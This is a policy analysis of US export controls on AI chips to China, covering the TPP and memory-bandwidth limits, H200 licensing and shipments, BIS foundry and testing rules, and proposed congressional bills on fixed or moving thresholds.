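According to Fortune (2025), the US government first signaled in late July that it might allow H20 sales again, as part of a trade truce with China. Crouse (2025) reports that in August President Trump agreed to let the sales resume in return for 15% of Nvidia's revenue from China. By then the Chinese government had become the obstacle. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July over alleged security flaws in the H20, and in September it barred some large companies from buying another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D.

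Nvidia had designed the RTX Pro 6000D to comply with the US restrictions. Reuters reported that its memory bandwidth was 1,398 GB/s, just under the 1,400 GB/s limit the government had set in April. Nvidia was now designing to the memory limit as it had to the limits on TPP and density.

### The two limits of January 2026

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25%. The Bureau of Industry and Security made this a licensing policy in January 2026. The bureau reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. A chip that reaches either limit stays under a presumption of denial.

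BIS did not explain the two numbers. The table compares them with commonly cited specifications. The B30A is a Blackwell chip that Nvidia proposed for China, reportedly with half the speed and memory bandwidth of a B300.

| Chip | TPP | Share of 21,000 | DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Share of 6,500 | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 11% | 4,000 | 62% | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 75% | 3,400 | 52% | Yes |
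| H200 | 15,824 | 75% | 4,800 | 74% | Yes |
| MI325X | 20,912 | 99.6% | 6,000 | 92% | Yes |
| B30A | about 28,000 | 133% | about 4,000 | 62% | No |
| B200 | 36,000 | 171% | 8,000 | 123% | No |

BIS probably set both limits to fit the MI325X, one of its two examples, since that chip falls just short of each. But Nvidia could raise the H200's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth by about 30% each and stay within the limits. BIS made this harder by restricting the policy to chips already on sale in the United States and requiring applicants to explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch.

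BIS needed the TPP limit as well as the memory limit because a memory limit alone would have allowed the B30A, which has slower memory than the H200 but nearly twice its TPP. A TPP limit alone would have allowed a chip with the H20's modest TPP and any amount of memory bandwidth.

The memory limit still has a gap because it covers only DRAM, and some inference chips keep the model's weights in SRAM, a faster kind of memory built into the processor. The first chip from the American company Groq has a TPP of about 6,000, 230 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of about 80,000 GB/s, and presumably no DRAM bandwidth. An operator would need more than 300 of these chips to hold the 70-gigabyte model from the earlier example, so the gap is expensive to use.

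Another gap concerns DRAM that a chip reaches through its links to other devices. BIS lets a company count traffic to this DRAM as interconnect bandwidth, which the rule requires applicants to report but does not limit.

The new limit was also looser than the April 2025 restrictions. The H200 has 20% more memory bandwidth than the H20, which had needed a licence nine months earlier because of its bandwidth. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, objects that the H200 also has more than six times the H20's processing power.

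Meeting both limits only makes a chip eligible for case-by-case review. The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay American orders, that the buyer is not a military user and that shipments stay within the 50% cap, and a US laboratory must test samples from every shipment. The policy covers only exports from the United States. Nvidia's manufacturer makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips bound for China must first pass through the United States, where they incur a 25% tariff.

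### What Nvidia has shipped

Licences came slowly. The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports* reported in February 2026 that Nvidia had its first licence but no revenue from it. In March, Nvidia had licences for several customers and was restarting production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026). By mid-May the US government had approved about ten Chinese companies.

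On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

China's government was also limiting the trade through its economic planning agency, which approves each purchase. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* reports that ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s around August, although their US licences apparently allowed up to 100,000 each. Most of the rest had to stay outside mainland China, largely in Hong Kong.

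In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. On 17 November it announced that it was no longer shipping them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that Nvidia gave no reason. BIS had released its rule on remote access a day earlier, but that rule did not withdraw the January policy.

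It is unclear how many H200s Chinese companies own. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all of them, each would have cost $4,000, a third of the price the Institute for Progress gives for the much weaker H20. Either Nvidia recorded most of those sales elsewhere or in other quarters, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

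### Should memory limits join TPP, replace it or go?

In April 2025 the Institute for Progress proposed that BIS either add memory bandwidth as a third parameter alongside TPP and performance density, or control any data-centre chip packaged with HBM that BIS already controls when it is exported separately. The main argument for such limits is that developers now run models to improve them. They use models to write training data, and in reinforcement learning a model writes large numbers of answers and learns from the scores they receive. A chip that is good only at inference can therefore help a developer build a better model. AI Frontiers' *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America’s AI Edge* adds that reasoning models get more of their ability from inference.

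Somala argues that BIS should act early because inference chips stay useful for longer. Somala estimates that a chip from the previous generation may deliver 60 to 70% of the latest one's inference performance, so chips that China buys before a control takes effect would keep much of their value for years.

Leicht's *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* sets out the opposing case without fully endorsing it. On this view, the original controls were meant to stop China from building the most advanced models, and American officials said repeatedly that they did not want to hold back its economy. China plans to use AI throughout its economy, so limits on inference chips look like an attack on its growth. China might retaliate, for example by restricting exports of raw materials. Selling Nvidia chips to China also delays the point when Chinese developers write all their software for Huawei's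 chips.

Leicht's main objection to this argument is that each H20 sold to China frees a Chinese chip for export, which would help Huawei compete with American companies abroad. The argument has also weakened over the past year, because the Chinese government has restricted imports of both the H20 and the H200 and so seems willing to give up computing power now to depend less on American chips. The claim that H20s are only for running models was too strong, since Tencent said it had trained Hunyuan-Large on them. But that model was far smaller than the largest of its time, and the H20 remains a poor choice for training frontier models.

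BIS has taken a position between the two sides. Its January rule uses memory bandwidth as a measure but sets the limit high enough to allow the H200, which is good at both training and inference. Kessler defended the rule by saying that controls should change with technology and that conditional sales of the H200 would strengthen American technology.

Some critics would rely less on chip controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that buyers will get around any single point of control. It suggests combining thresholds on training compute with controls on who can use the trained models. This would address inference more directly than a memory limit does, but it would not stop anyone from running a model with freely downloadable weights, such as DeepSeek's.

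Limiting both TPP and memory bandwidth is safer than limiting only one, because a regulator cannot know in advance what kind of work a buyer will do or which software it will use. Replacing TPP with memory bandwidth for inference chips would be simpler, and the first two rows of the table of tokens per second support it. But in the last row, and when reading a prompt, the chip that can do more arithmetic is faster.

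BIS has not yet applied this reasoning to aggregate limits. The November 2026 rule limits remote access to 12 million aggregate TPP and sets no limit on memory. The National Law Review notes that the rule also leaves out 3A090.c. The table shows how much memory bandwidth a Chinese customer could rent within the limit, depending on the chip.

| Chip | Chips within 12 million TPP | Memory bandwidth of each (GB/s) | Total (millions of GB/s) |
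|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2,403 | 2,000 | 4.8 |
| H100 | 758 | 3,400 | 2.6 |
| H200 | 758 | 4,800 | 3.6 |
| B200 | 333 | 8,000 | 2.7 |
| B300 | 214 | 8,000 | 1.7 |

For the same total TPP, a customer who wants to run models with long contexts would do better with old A100s than with B300s, which supply about a third as much memory bandwidth. If BIS limited only total memory bandwidth, for example to 3.6 million GB/s, the customer could rent 750 H200s with a total TPP of 11.9 million or 450 B300s with 25.2 million.

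## Who establishes a chip's TPP?

Every limit on TPP, whether for one chip or a whole data centre, depends on an accurate figure for the chip's TPP. The company that designs the chip usually calculates this figure, rather than BIS, and the exporters and data centres that handle the chip later mostly rely on it. Since 2025, BIS has added checks when a factory makes the chip and when an exporter ships it to China.

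### The manufacturer's own claim

Under BIS's notes, the TPP calculation starts from the highest processing rate the manufacturer claims in its published material. A reseller of H200s, or an official checking a shipment of them, needs only Nvidia's data sheet to calculate the chip's TPP. Manufacturers have a commercial reason not to understate the rate, because buyers compare data sheets.

The incentive reverses near a threshold. If a chip's true TPP is slightly above a limit, publishing a lower figure could open a closed market. A company that designs a chip for its own use or for a single customer may publish no figures, so its foundry and exporter can rely only on what the company tells them.

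Press reports in late 2022 described Chinese designers, including Alibaba and the start-up Biren, lowering the rated speeds of their new chips to get below the limits BIS had just set. The designers relied on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make the chips, and TSMC needed a licence to make any that were above the limits.

The 2022 limits made this easy. Suppose a chip performed 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 5,120. Slowing it by 7% would have lowered the score to about 4,760, below the limit of 4,800. The buyer would hardly have noticed.

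A designer can lower a chip's rated TPP in several ways. It can permanently disable part of the chip, as Nvidia did with the H20, which makes the chip slower. It can cap the clock speed in software, which a buyer may be able to undo. Or it can publish a figure lower than the chip's actual maximum. The first method complies with the rules, but the last does not, because TPP is supposed to be the theoretical maximum. All three produce the same data sheet, so a control based on rated performance needs some way to check the chip itself.

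The performance-density limit of 2023 made small reductions in TPP useless for most data-centre chips. If the chip in the example had a die of 800 square millimetres, its designer would now have to cut its TPP by more than half, to below 2,400, to avoid 3A090. That would leave the buyer with much less computing power. Understating the TPP instead would be more valuable than before, but also easier to expose, since any buyer who ran the chip could see that it was twice as fast as its rating.

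### What a foundry can see

A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The customer sends it a file of the shapes to print on the silicon, but the file does not include the speed at which the customer will run the finished chip. In its January 2025 rule on due diligence, BIS (2025) wrote that contracts could forbid a foundry from analysing confidential design files, and that it can be hard to work out a chip's performance from them anyway.

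A customer can order dies from a foundry and hire a different company to package them, so the foundry may never see the final product. Two dies that are each well under a TPP limit could exceed it when packaged together.

BIS had given foundries a list of "red flags" in October 2023. Under one of them, a foundry should investigate any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), whatever the customer said about the chip's performance. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also meet the limits in 3A090. Nvidia's L4, for example, has about 36 billion transistors and no HBM, but its performance density puts it under 3A090.a.

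In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights reportedly found a TSMC-made die in Huawei's Ascend 910B, although US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC had reportedly made matching dies for the Chinese chip designer Sophgo, which denied having any business with Huawei. BIS did not name the case in the January 2025 rule, but it said that companies trying to evade the controls used intermediaries and shell companies and might misrepresent their chips' performance.

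### The presumption of January 2025

BIS responded by reversing the burden of proof. When a foundry or packaging company exports an advanced logic chip, it must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is for data centres. A chip counts as advanced if the foundry used a process of the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer, or non-planar transistors. The nanometre figure is the name of a manufacturing generation and no longer matches the size of any part of the chip.

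Under the 2025 rule, there were three ways to overcome the presumption:

1. The designer is "approved" or "authorised".
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the transistor count is below a limit.
3. An approved packaging company attests to the same thing.

Approved designers are companies that the US government has vetted. The first list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Taiwan's MediaTek. BIS accepts the TPP and performance density that these companies report for their chips, so the designer still establishes the TPP of most of the world's AI chips.

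Authorised designers have not been through this vetting. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or one of the allied countries that BIS lists, and neither they nor a parent company may be based in Macau or an embargoed country. They must give their foundry information about themselves, and every quarter the foundry sends this to BIS with the names and quantities of the chips it sold them. The foundry also fills in a questionnaire about each of these customers, with questions such as whether anyone seems to be overpaying or whether a freight company is listed as the final destination.

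BIS meant this status to be temporary. From April 2026, a designer would have had to apply for approval to keep it, and would have kept it for only 180 days after applying. In April BIS postponed the start of these rules to 31 December 2026.

Overcoming the presumption does not exempt a chip from the control. If the foundry knows that a chip's TPP is above 4,800, 3A090.a still covers it, no matter how few transistors it has.

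### Why transistors stand in for TPP

BIS wanted measures that a foundry could verify. The foundry knows which process it used, and it can learn from the packaging company how many transistors the finished package contains. Transistor count is also related to TPP, because a chip needs a great many multiply-accumulate units, which are made of transistors, to do hundreds of trillions of operations per second.

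The foundry approximates a package's transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the dies. Nvidia's A100 has a die of 826 square millimetres, and TSMC's 7-nanometre process can fit about 91 million transistors into each square millimetre, so the approximate count is 75 billion. The chip actually has 54 billion, because designers never pack a whole chip at the maximum density.

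The limit for the second and third routes is 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, it rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The rule's introduction does not mention 2028, when the limit is presumably still 35 billion. BIS treats chips without HBM more leniently, probably because almost all data-centre AI chips use HBM. The table shows how large a die can be before its approximate transistor count reaches 30 billion, using commonly cited densities for TSMC's processes.

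| Process | Transistors per mm² (millions) | Die area at 30 billion (mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 29 | 1,034 |
| 7 nm | 91 | 330 |
| 5 nm | 138 | 217 |
| 3 nm | 216 | 139 |

The largest die a factory can make is about 858 square millimetres, so no single 16-nanometre die can reach the limit. A 110-square-millimetre phone processor made at 3 nanometres would have about 24 billion transistors by this approximation, which is also under the limit.

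The test is less reliable for newer processes. A 200-square-millimetre AI chip made with a 5-nanometre process, and as fast for its size as the H100, would have an approximate transistor count of 27.6 billion. That is below the limit of 30 billion, so the chip would pass. But its TPP would be about 3,900 and its performance density 19.4, which puts it well inside 3A090.a. If its designer lied about the TPP, the transistor count would not reveal it. BIS thought it "very unlikely" that a chip below the limit would be an advanced AI chip. That was a fair description of the chips on sale at the time, but someone trying to evade the control could design a powerful chip that stays below the limit. A large chip for a network switch or a self-driving car may also fail the test despite a low TPP, because it has more than 30 billion transistors.

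### What changed in November 2026

In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security kept the presumption but made it harder to overcome for designers in countries that need a licence for advanced AI chips. The bureau said the change would give the US government oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in third countries.

According to the National Law Review, BIS removed both routes based on transistor counts for these designers. The change applies to any designer located in one of the countries concerned or whose ultimate parent is there, so a Chinese-owned design firm in Germany would also lose both routes. The countries are those in the three groups covered by the 2023 licence requirement and the five added in November, including Singapore.

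| Way to overcome the presumption | Who vouches for the chip | Open to designers from the countries concerned? |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or authorised designer | The designer | Yes, if it has that status |
| Transistor count, foundry does the packaging | The foundry | Not since November 2026 |
| Transistor count, approved packaging company | The packaging company | Not since November 2026 |

Chinese-owned designers can be neither approved nor authorised, so they seem to have no route left. A designer in Singapore can still apply for approval, but it must convince US officials that it has a record of complying with export controls, which is difficult for a new company.

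BIS also now requires foundries and packaging companies to get a licence to ship a 3A090.a chip anywhere in the world, including to the United States, if its designer is neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight point out that this immediately affects designers in Israel, which is not among the countries whose companies can be authorised.

Approved status is now worth less to the packaging companies that have it. Six of the first 24 companies on BIS's list were Korean, including Samsung. The South Korean article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) described the approved companies' route as a fast track for orders from chip designers in third countries, and reported concern that restricting it would hurt Samsung's foundry business and Korean packagers.

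### TSMC's paused shipments

A few days after the rule took effect, Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC had paused several shipments while it checked whether its customers complied. The pause affected both Chinese and non-Chinese designers, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of the report, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. A source told Nikkei that the rule reached far beyond data-centre chips, to phone processors, chips for autonomous driving and other consumer electronics, and that delays would hit many start-ups in Asia. Factories have used the 16- and 14-nanometre processes for about ten years, and Tom's Hardware notes that phones, televisions and cars contain chips made this way.

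The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) adds that TSMC had not confirmed the pause and that the reports did not say how many shipments it covered or how long it would last.

The presumption about 16-nanometre chips dates from January 2025, although Tom's Hardware presents it as new and says that the controls previously covered only high-performance AI chips. Until November, a foundry could overcome the presumption for a television chip by packaging the chip itself and attesting to a transistor count that the chip could not exceed. That attestation no longer helps with a Chinese designer's television chip. American, Japanese or Taiwanese designers without a parent company in the countries concerned can still use the earlier routes.

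The scope of the presumption is somewhat unclear. The passage of the regulation that the Vanguard USA quotes applies it to chips made at 16/14 nanometres or below that also meet criteria on transistor count. On a narrow reading, a small television chip would not meet those criteria, so its designer would have no presumption to overcome. According to the rule's introduction, however, designers from the countries concerned can no longer overcome the presumption without approved or authorised status, and Tom's Hardware interprets the rule as covering chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors and no HBM. TSMC's reported pause makes sense if its lawyers were unsure which reading BIS would enforce.

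If the broad reading is right, BIS has given up some accuracy to make evasion harder. A 16-nanometre television chip has far less TPP than an AI chip, and the foundry can tell this from the size of the die. But the transistor count would not have been enough to identify a small AI die made with a newer process, and a foundry cannot independently check the TPP that a shell company declares. BIS could have kept the transistor route for 16-nanometre chips, where it works well, and closed it only for newer processes. It is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

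### Independent tests before export

The January 2026 rule on sales to China is the only rule under which the Bureau of Industry and Security requires someone other than the seller to check the TPP of finished chips. Before an exporter can ship H200s or similar chips under it, a testing laboratory has to certify that the specifications in the licence application are accurate. The laboratory must confirm that the chip's TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the amount of DRAM inside its package are no higher than stated.

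The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the tests there and have no stake in any company involved in the sale. It can test a sample of the chips, but it chooses the sample itself so that the exporter can't submit chips slowed down for the test. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason. The exporter still picks the laboratory and pays its fees.

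BIS does not say how to test TPP, which is hard to measure because it is a theoretical maximum. Suppose a laboratory runs a large matrix multiplication on an H200 and records 900 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The chip's TPP is then at least 900 × 16 = 14,400, which is consistent with the stated 15,824. A result of 1,100 trillion would mean a TPP of at least 17,600 and prove the stated figure too low. But no speed test can show that a chip is unable to run faster, for example after a software change. To rule that out, the laboratory would have to establish how many arithmetic units are active and what limits their clock speed, and it would probably need the manufacturer's help.

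Accuracy matters most for AMD's MI325X, whose TPP is only 0.4% below the limit of 21,000 for case-by-case review. Real programs fall short of a chip's peak speed by much more than that, so a speed test could not show whether the MI325X was just under the limit or just over it.

The applicant must also state the chip's peak power consumption at maximum TPP. BIS does not explain why, but the figure may help officials notice a chip that draws far more power than its stated speed would need. BIS says it will also routinely check applicants' statements itself, by whatever methods it thinks appropriate.

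### Aggregate TPP in licence applications

Applicants may also have to state the aggregate TPP of each item. The AI Diffusion Rule required this, and the National Law Review does not list the requirement among the provisions that BIS removed in November 2026. For 10,000 H200s, the entry would be 158.24 million.

For sales to China, applicants must also show that they are within the 50% cap on shipments, which is measured in aggregate TPP. An error in the chip's TPP would not affect whether they meet the cap, but a false count of American shipments would. The laboratory examines only the chips, so BIS has to check the count using the company's sales records.

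For the limit on remote access, by contrast, a data centre adds up the TPP of different products, and BIS does not require a laboratory to test them. If the stated figures were 10% too low, a centre that reported 12 million TPP would be providing 13.3 million. Such an error is unlikely for Nvidia's and AMD's main products, because thousands of customers know how fast they are. The figures deserve more suspicion for custom chips that only the designer and one operator have used.

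## Should the thresholds stay fixed or move?

BIS wrote its limits on single chips as fixed numbers, with no formula for changing them. It set the first one, 4,800, just below the TPP of Nvidia's A100 from 2020 and has kept it there. Nvidia's fastest chip now has a TPP 29 times that limit. Officials, companies and members of Congress disagree about whether to keep the limits fixed, raise them as American chips improve, or tie them to what Chinese companies can make.

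### How far chips have moved past 4,800

| Year | Nvidia's fastest data-centre chip | TPP | Multiple of 4,800 | 4,800 as a share of its TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | A100 | 4,992 | 1.04 | 96% |
| 2021 | A100 | 4,992 | 1.04 | 96% |
| 2022 | H100 | 15,824 | 3.3 | 30% |
| 2023 | H100 | 15,824 | 3.3 | 30% |
| 2024 | B200 | 36,000 | 7.5 | 13% |
| 2025 | B300 | 56,000 | 11.7 | 9% |
| 2026 | Rubin | 140,000 | 29.2 | 3% |

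The highest TPP of any chip doubled about every 15 months, roughly the pace at which the US government raised its limit on whole computers between 1996 and 2002. If BIS had kept its limit 4% below the fastest chip's TPP, the limit would now be about 135,000. Fast 4-bit modes account for part of the rise in the highest TPP since 2024.

The newer limit of 21,000 for case-by-case review has become outdated even faster. When BIS set it in January 2026, it was 38% of the TPP of Nvidia's fastest chip, the B300, and it is now 15% of Rubin's.

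Gaming and workstation cards have improved more slowly, but some are already above 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 5090, the 2025 successor to the RTX 4090, has a TPP of about 6,700, and its RTX Pro 6000 workstation card has about 8,000. The cheaper RTX 5080 has about 3,600, 15% more than the card it replaced. At that rate, its successors would reach 4,800 in about two generations, and Nvidia would have to notify BIS before selling them in China. A fixed limit therefore gradually covers products that BIS did not mean to control.

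### Keeping the limit fixed

The argument for a fixed limit predates TPP. Three weeks before the first controls on AI chips, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, gave a speech rejecting the "sliding scale" that had guided earlier export controls, under which the United States tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its rivals (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips because so many other technologies depend on them. He also cited the sanctions on Russia as evidence that export controls could weaken an adversary's forces over time.

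Sullivan did not propose a number, but a fixed limit follows from this aim. American companies keep buying faster chips while Chinese companies can freely buy only chips below the 2022 limit, so the gap between the chips available to each grows every year without any new rule.

However, the difference grows only in what Chinese companies can buy. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,000, so banning American chips with a TPP of 5,000 no longer keeps that level of performance from Chinese developers. After the 2022 rule, one member of Congress passed on a similar warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in 2023 that it shared the concern about controls that put American companies at a disadvantage.

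Defenders of the fixed limit can answer that the number of chips China has matters more than the performance of its best one. In an August 2025 letter published by the House Select Committee on China (2025), its chairman, John Moolenaar, cited a Commerce Department projection that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. If Chinese factories could not meet demand, even an American chip weaker than the 910C would add to China's total computing power.

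That argument is getting somewhat weaker as Huawei's output grows. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by former congressman Todd Tiahrt, says Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The figure counts chips, not TPP, and may include weak models.

A fixed limit is the easiest for companies to plan around, and Nvidia designed the H20 and L20 to fit just under it. But the government can add new restrictions at any time, as it did for the H20 in April 2025.

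### Raising the limit as American chips improve

Nvidia and several officials in the Trump administration favour selling China chips that are behind the best American ones but good enough to compete with Huawei's. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended sales of the H20 by calling it Nvidia's "fourth best" chip, according to The Hill's *Top Republican on House China panel questions reversal of Nvidia chip curbs*. The approval of the H200 five months later followed similar logic, since Nvidia had already moved on to its newer Blackwell chips.

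Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that shutting the company out of China gives Huawei a protected home market where it can grow and improve its chips. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against tighter limits. Tiahrt compares AI chips to commercial satellites, which Congress, with his vote, put under the same export rules as missiles in 1998. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of the US restrictions.

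Huawei's growth fits this argument, but American controls may not have caused it. The Chinese government has also restricted purchases of the H20 and H200, so Huawei would have had some protection from competition even if the United States had allowed unlimited sales.

The administration has not published a formula for how far a chip must be behind Nvidia's fastest to be exported. A limit of 15% of the fastest chip's TPP would fit the record surprisingly well. It would have been 2,374 in 2023, just above the H20's 2,368, and would be 21,000 today. The limit would have risen nearly ninefold in three years even if Chinese chipmakers had made no progress.

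In the House Select Committee on China letter, Moolenaar objects to tying the limit to American technology. He argues that Chinese developers would then get better chips whenever American ones improve, and could use them to compete with American AI companies.

A limit of this kind would also be hard to administer. Nvidia could raise it by releasing a faster chip or by advertising a higher rate for an existing one. If officials used Rubin's inference rate, which gives a TPP of 200,000, the 15% limit would rise from 21,000 to 30,000, and the B30A, with a TPP of about 28,000, would qualify. Gaming cards would be less of a problem because the limit would rise faster than their TPP.

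### Tying the limit to Chinese chips

Moolenaar's letter proposes a "rolling technical threshold". American companies could sell China chips slightly better than the best that Chinese companies make in commercial quantities. Buyers would have a reason to stay with American hardware but would gain little computing power per chip. BIS would set the limit each year using TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth.

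In April 2026 Moolenaar turned the idea into a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *SCALE Act* (2026). It caps the limit at 110% of the performance of the best qualifying Chinese chip. To qualify, a chip must be designed by a company from a country of concern and made in China, at a volume that could meet at least 25% of the combined demand for AI hardware in countries of concern.

In September 2025 Huawei announced its planned chips through 2028, which give a basis for estimating where the limit might go. The table assumes that each chip arrives on time and in sufficient numbers, and that TPP is the only measure.

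| Huawei chip | Release | TPP | 110% of TPP | Which of the H200, MI325X and B200 are below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | about 12,000 | 13,200 | None |
| Ascend 950 | 2026 | 8,000 | 8,800 | None |
| Ascend 960 | late 2027 | 16,000 | 17,600 | H200 |
| Ascend 970 | late 2028 | 32,000 | 35,200 | H200 and MI325X |

China could buy the H200 once Huawei had the 960 in volume production, but the B200 would still be slightly above the limit in 2028, four years after its release. The 950 has a lower TPP than the 910C, mainly because Huawei made it faster in short number formats but slower in 16-bit arithmetic. The 950 would not lower the limit, because the bill forbids lowering it unless the Commerce Department identifies a specific security threat.

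The production test could keep the limit from taking effect. If demand in China equals 4 million H100s a year, a quarter of that is 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.3 million 910Cs. In early 2026 Huawei was shipping about 1.1 million chips a year across all its models. The 910C might also fail the test because of where it comes from. In December 2025 Moolenaar wrote that Huawei's flagship chip appeared to come from Taiwan and South Korea (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2025). If no Chinese chip qualifies, BIS would have to refuse licences for everything in 3A090. That would stop almost all sales of American chips to China, although the bill is meant partly to keep China dependent on them.

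In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026), Moolenaar says the bill would base the controls on "objective metrics". Companies would know that the limit was unlikely to fall, but not how much it would rise. A new chip takes several years to design, but the limit would depend on yearly estimates of Chinese production, with some of the evidence in a classified annex.

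### Limits relative to American supply

A limit on total TPP can also move with the amount of computing power in the United States, as the January 2026 cap does for each product. That cap has allowed approvals for large quantities of chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. If they were all H200s, their total would be 13.9 billion TPP.

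Moolenaar wants to limit China's total computing power. His letter suggested keeping it below 10% of America's, and the SCALE Act lowers the limit to 5%. The total includes Chinese-made chips, imported chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. If a sale would take China over 5%, BIS would presume that it should refuse the licence.

This part of the bill could block sales that the rolling limit would allow. Suppose the United States has computing power equal to 20 million H100s, so that China's 5% share can be 1 million. If all of Huawei's chips were 910Cs, a year of its shipments at the early 2026 rate would equal about 870,000 H100s. Faster Chinese chips would raise the limit on each American chip, but they would also use up the 5%, leaving little or no room to sell the newly eligible chips.

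An exporter could not check such a total from its own sales records the way it can for a single product. Officials would have to estimate how many chips Chinese companies own and rent, including smuggled ones.

### Bills that would put TPP into law

Congress has so far left the TPP limits to BIS, but several bills would change that.

| Bill | Limit in TPP | How the limit could change | Status on 5 December 2026 |
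|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act (2025) | Policy of refusing licences at 4,800 or more | No formula | Dropped from the defence bill for fiscal 2026 |
| SAFE Chips Act (2025) | BIS's existing limits on TPP and density | Frozen for 30 months | Not law |
| SCALE Act (2026) | Up to 110% of the best qualifying Chinese chip | Yearly | Introduced in the House |
| AI OVERWATCH Act (2026) | Licence from 4,800, refusal from 21,000 | By BIS, after a delay | Cleared for the final defence bill for fiscal 2027 |

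The GAIN AI Act mainly aimed to put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones. Its text in the Congressional Record (2025) also made it US policy to refuse licences for the most powerful chips, including those with a "total processing power" of 4,800 or more. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the bill would cover older chips too.

Senators introduced the SAFE Chips Act in December 2025, just before President Trump approved the H200. The bill would have blocked licences for any chip more powerful than those the government had already allowed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Block Nvidia From Selling Top AI Chips to China* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Senators lobby for SAFE Chips Act* reports that the H20 and AMD's MI308 would therefore have been the best chips available to China for 30 months. AIP's *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted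 to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* (2026) lists no co-sponsors for that bill.

The AI OVERWATCH Act has gone furthest. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the House committee approved a version by 42 votes to 2 in January. The White House adviser David Sacks opposed it and agreed with a post saying it would limit the president's ability to use chip controls strategically. In July Senator Jim Banks added the bill to the Senate's defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

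The version that Banks introduced in April, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), has two tiers for China and other countries of concern:

- Chips above BIS's current limits on TPP and density need a licence. So do chips with a DRAM bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s, an interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s or a combined 1,700 GB/s, which brings in the H20.
- BIS must refuse licences for chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 21. For chips that first went on sale after 1 January 2026, refusal begins at BIS's current limits, such as a TPP of 4,800.

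The H200, with a density of 19.4, would stay in the first tier, while a new chip with a third of its TPP would be in the second. Ranking chips by date makes little sense, but it would stop Nvidia from designing new ones to fit just below a TPP of 21,000, as it designed the H20 to fit below 2,400.

Both tiers exclude chips not designed or marketed for data centres, however high their TPP. The bill would therefore not cover gaming cards whose TPP rises above 4,800, though BIS's own rules would still apply to them. It would also cancel existing licences and block new ones until two weeks after the administration sends Congress a strategy for winning the AI race.

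The bill uses BIS's definition of TPP as it stood on 1 January 2026, so BIS could not loosen these limits by rewriting the formula. BIS could change the limits starting 24 months after sending Congress the strategy, if a committee of several agencies approved and Congress had 30 days' notice. If the strategy arrived in mid-2027, BIS could not change the limit of 21,000 until at least mid-2029. At the recent pace of improvement, Nvidia's fastest chip would by then have a TPP of more than 500,000. Huawei's Ascend 970, with a TPP above 21,000, would have been out for months if Huawei kept to its schedule.

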